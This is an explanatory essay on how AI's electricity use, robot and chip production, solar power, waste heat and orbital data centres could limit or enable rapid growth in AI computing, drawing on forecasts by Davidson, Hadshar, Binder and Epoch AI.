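Data centres built for AI used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If energy per task fell tenfold over that year, AI did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind, which more than offset the energy saved on each task. This estimate is rough because the electricity also covers training.

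Economists call this a rebound. When a service becomes cheaper, people use it more, and the extra use cancels some of the saving or, as here, outweighs it. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Part of the increase comes from more people using AI. The IEA reports that the major providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier. The rest comes from heavier use and larger models. Simple questions contribute little, since answering every internet search with a short AI reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. Long reasoning, video and agents take far more energy, and many of these uses would have been too expensive at the old efficiency. In an extreme case, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers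 pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A year at that pace would be a 4,000-fold increase, far larger than any measured gain in efficiency.

Developers also use efficiency gains to build more capable models. A company that learns to train a model with a third of the computation can either save money or train a model that is effectively three times as large, and Forethought notes that companies are generally much more excited by the second option.

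A rebound could end if people ran out of things they want AI to do, or if a shortage of chips held total energy use down while efficiency kept improving. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to make AI companies work harder on serving models efficiently. But in a software-only explosion, chip owners would have good reason to run their chips at full power, because each one would do more valuable research than before. They would also be willing to pay more for additional chips and electricity, so better software would probably increase competition for both.

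## How far growth could go on Earth and in space

Sunlight on Earth could in principle power about 10,000 times as much AI as existed at the end of 2026, and the Sun's whole output could power billions of times more than that. Neither limit would slow the early years of an intelligence explosion. How soon growth approached these limits would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines, and estimates of the doubling time range from days to years.

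### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which AI and robots build factories, power plants and more robots, which then build still more. They expect the loop to pass through three stages.

At first AI would direct human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them on each task. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing average workers closer to the best would double output, running every firm like the top firms would triple it, and office workers who moved to manual jobs might double it again. These factors come from differences between workers and firms today. Ten times the output would need far more materials and machines, which can't come from advice alone.

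Next, robots would replace human labour. Output could then grow as fast as robots and factories could copy themselves. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines would do the building. Small things tend to copy themselves faster than large ones; bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than rats.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than an intelligence explosion, because AI can learn office work from documents and recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. They also expect it to go more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots perhaps every one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a better model at once after training it, but needs years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

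As Davidson and MacAskill also argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the case for an industrial explosion is in one respect stronger than the case for a software explosion. A software explosion fizzles out if new ideas become harder to find too quickly, but factories that can copy themselves keep multiplying without new ideas as long as they have energy and materials.

### How fast the machines could double

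American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, their total value would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this estimate to a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and be better managed.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed estimate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if robots did all the work and every industry's output went into new capacity, the whole system would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, partly because nobody would be available to staff many more factories. If the owners of an automated economy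 reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

The first years would be slower because hardly any of the robots exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. AI's power use has been doubling every year. If that continued while the world's electricity supply grew as in Binder's model, AI's share of electricity would rise from under 2 per cent at the end of 2026 to about 14 per cent four years later.

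Binder also answers the objection that robots may never do every job. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes those workers can learn the remaining task.

The power supply is the slowest part of the system to copy. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy needed to build it, and this limits how fast an economy that runs on it can grow. With today's solar panels, the whole economy Binder describes would take nearly two years to double.

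In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs a solar power system that can be copied quickly. The panels last one year instead of 25, so they need much less material. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After adding the factories that make it and the time needed to move materials between them, he gets a doubling time of ten days to a month. The design needs abundant robots and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

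Other industries might not keep up with power generation. Binder thinks robot and chip production could be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer. A wafer now spends about three months in the factory, so a chip industry that doubled every few weeks would probably need a new way of making chips.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, early in the build-up | 4 years, then 2 | Few robots at the start |
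| Automated economy on solar power | nearly 2 years | Present production methods |
| Automated economy | about 1 year | Present methods, including fossil fuels |
| Solar power system | 10 days to a month | New design, abundant robots |
| Robots, eventually | days or weeks | Technology far beyond today's |

The last row is the least certain. Davidson and Hadshar support it by comparison with animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also extrapolate from how products get cheaper as output grows. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling of production, so they halve after about three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar extend similar trends over a billionfold increase in robots. Their middle case gives a doubling time of a few hours and their most aggressive case less than a second,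 which suggests that the method breaks down over such a large range.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls biological growth rates weak evidence, because nobody knows whether the analogy holds for machines. By contrast, one commenter on *The industrial explosion*, the forum version of the essay, saw no reason to treat the speed of evolved animals as a maximum, and another proposed starting with robots made of living tissue.

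### How many robots factories could make by 2030

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. They estimate that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Industrial robot arms are an older product. Manufacturers made 570,000 of them in 2025, and production was doubling every eight years.

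Past surges in demand give some idea of how much production can speed up. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the historical cases most like robotics, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at top speed, and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

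Most components, such as cameras, batteries and bearings, are already made in such large numbers that they would not limit robot production. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The robot in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, manufacturers could build only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 output.

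Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Ten million robots working three shifts would do the work of about 30 million people, under 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

The study assumes human engineers and managers and mostly leaves out robots that build robots. It therefore describes the years before an industrial explosion, when robots would add little to the supply of chips or power.

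### The ceiling on chip production

Davidson and colleagues ask how far production could grow if only physical limits mattered. They estimate that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could then increase the total supply of energy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by about 300,000. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply it by roughly another billion.

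The table adds up the orders of magnitude for the three factors in effective compute. It uses 12 for software, from the current version of the note by Davidson and colleagues, instead of the earlier 13. The last column gives a more cautious sum that counts only the software gain from matching the brain's learning efficiency, keeps chips within CMOS limits, and uses a lower figure for production.

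| Source of growth | Davidson and colleagues | Cautious sum |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 5 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 2 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 4 |
| **Total on Earth** | **23** | **11** |
| All the Sun's energy | 9 more, for a total of 32 | not counted |

The production figure falls from 5 to 4 mainly because AI has already used part of the room for growth. At the end of 2026, AI would use about 60 gigawatts, or up to 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity. Reaching 10 to 30 per cent would require a 6- to 18-fold increase, not a hundredfold one.

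The 3,000-fold increase in energy also looks high. Binder calculates that his solar power system would supply 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth, about 1,700 times today's average electricity generation. Multiplying 1,700 by 6 to 18 gives a factor of 10,000 to 30,000. Panels at sea could add more, but people would presumably want to keep most of the land. Covering 1 per cent of the land, an area about the size of Mongolia, would supply 60 terawatts. If AI used 30 per cent of that, it would have 300 times the power it had at the end of 2026.

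Materials would run short before sunlight did. Covering all land with Binder's design would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, three and a half times the world's known resources. Data centres running 1,000 terawatts of AI would need even more, 30 billion tonnes, at 30 tonnes per megawatt. Growth on that scale therefore requires designs built from common elements such as aluminium, iron and carbon. Davidson and Hadshar think this is possible, because material shortages have not capped economic growth in the past and the human body shows that a capable machine can be made of abundant elements. However, neither point shows that anyone can make an advanced chip from those elements.

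Even the cautious total of 11 orders of magnitude is about twice as many as separate GPT-2 from GPT-4 in effective compute. An intelligence explosion could stop long before that, but not because Earth had run out of energy.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world now uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts. A hundred times as much would be 2,000 terawatts, and Earth's surface is 510 trillion square metres, so the added heat would be

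2 × 10^15 watts ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 square metres ≈ 4 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a similar effect on Earth's energy balance and would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach this point in less than seven years. More efficient chips would do more computing for the same heat, but each joule they used would still produce the same amount of heat.

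The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the surface, such as nuclear power or fossil fuels. Solar power is different because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A panel turns some of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat in a data centre instead of in the ground below the panel.

Solar power adds heat only where panels are darker than the surface they cover. Suppose bright desert sand reflects 35 per cent of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent. The panel then absorbs an extra 25 per cent of the sunlight. If it turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, it adds about 1.25 joules of heat for each joule it supplies. Over dark ocean it would add almost none. A nuclear power station releases about three joules of heat for each joule of electricity. Solar power therefore raises the limit a great deal without removing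 it, and panels that reflected the wavelengths they couldn't use would raise it further.

### Data centres in orbit

A computer in orbit releases its heat into space and needs no land or grid connection. A solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as on Earth, according to Google's introduction to Project Suncatcher, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025). Supporters also hope to avoid delays in getting power on the ground. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power for a* (2026) reports that a new AI data centre can wait 5 to 15 years for power in some places, but adds that a few servers launched in the meantime don't replace a large data centre.

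Tests of AI computing in space have been very small so far. Google launched a satellite on 1 October 2026 for a year of experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure, Google taking the data*). It carries four AI chips but generates only about 1 kilowatt, so it runs one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes (TechRadar, *Just a moonshot?*). One chip ran a language model that wrote a haiku about being in space. Starcloud had put an H100 chip into orbit a year earlier.

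SpaceX has much larger plans, and American regulators have licensed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind, with a first deadline in 2033 (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes the computer Nvidia has designed for them. It fits 72 AI chips into a third of the usual space, and the first launch is due in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). Another planned SpaceX satellite would have 250 kilowatts of power (SatNews, 2026, *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput*). A million satellites of that size would have 250 gigawatts, about four times the capacity of all AI at the end of 2026.

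Cooling is harder in a vacuum because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A perfect radiator at temperature T sheds σT⁴ watts per square metre from each side, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) that is 459 watts, or about 920 from both sides. Shedding one gigawatt at that temperature would take at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, and more if sunlight or heat from Earth reached it. Running the radiator at 350 kelvin would nearly halve the area.

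The need to radiate heat makes computing in orbit harder but does not prevent it. A 250-kilowatt satellite would need about 270 square metres of radiator, roughly the area of a tennis court, and solar panels about three times as large. Google concluded from early research that physics does not rule out computing in orbit, but listed heat, reliability and links to the ground as unsolved engineering problems, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

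Launch cost is a tighter limit. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $54,500 in 1981 and $1,500 in 2021, according to PPC Land's *Google targets 2027 for space based AI computing prototype launch*. If satellites weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be very light, a gigawatt of them would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $15 billion to launch at the 2021 price. On Earth, electricity for the same gigawatt costs about $3.8 billion over five years. The launch price would have to fall to $380 per kilogram to match that, although a satellite also saves the cost of a building.

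SpaceX is counting on its Starship rocket to lower the price. Canales reports that Starship has reached orbit twice and has approval for about 145 launches a year. At 100 tonnes per launch, that could put about 1.5 gigawatts into orbit a year. SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, and also doubts that chips will last long enough in orbit. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned regulators over the plan, but the launch figures support his doubts about its scale.

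Elon Musk has forecast that, from around the end of 2028, SpaceX will probably add more computing power in orbit each month than the world adds on the ground. If AI's power use keeps doubling every year, it will grow by about 10 gigawatts a month on the ground in 2028. On the same assumptions, matching that in orbit would take around 1,000 Starship launches a month. SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital data centres might never become commercially viable.

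Google's head of data-centre energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said in 2026 that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. Launch costs alone would not explain so large a gap. Beals, who leads Suncatcher, did not expect orbit to become cheaper within five years. Corio also said that the United States has enough power, and that the obstacles are permits and grid studies. If she is right, faster permits would help AI companies more this decade than putting data centres in orbit.

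### Materials from space

Orbit would matter more if heat or land began to limit growth on Earth. But at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, 1,000 terawatts of satellites would weigh 10 billion tonnes, or 100 million Starship loads. Growth on that scale would need mines and factories on the Moon or the asteroids, which nobody has built.

Capturing all the Sun's light would take a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. At Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre would together have nearly the mass of Mercury. Epoch AI notes that Armstrong and Sandberg have analysed a way to take planets apart and argued that within decades people could start a project to settle the reachable universe. Almost nobody has estimated how long AI systems of a given ability would take to build such things. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, which would take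 30 years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one a month.
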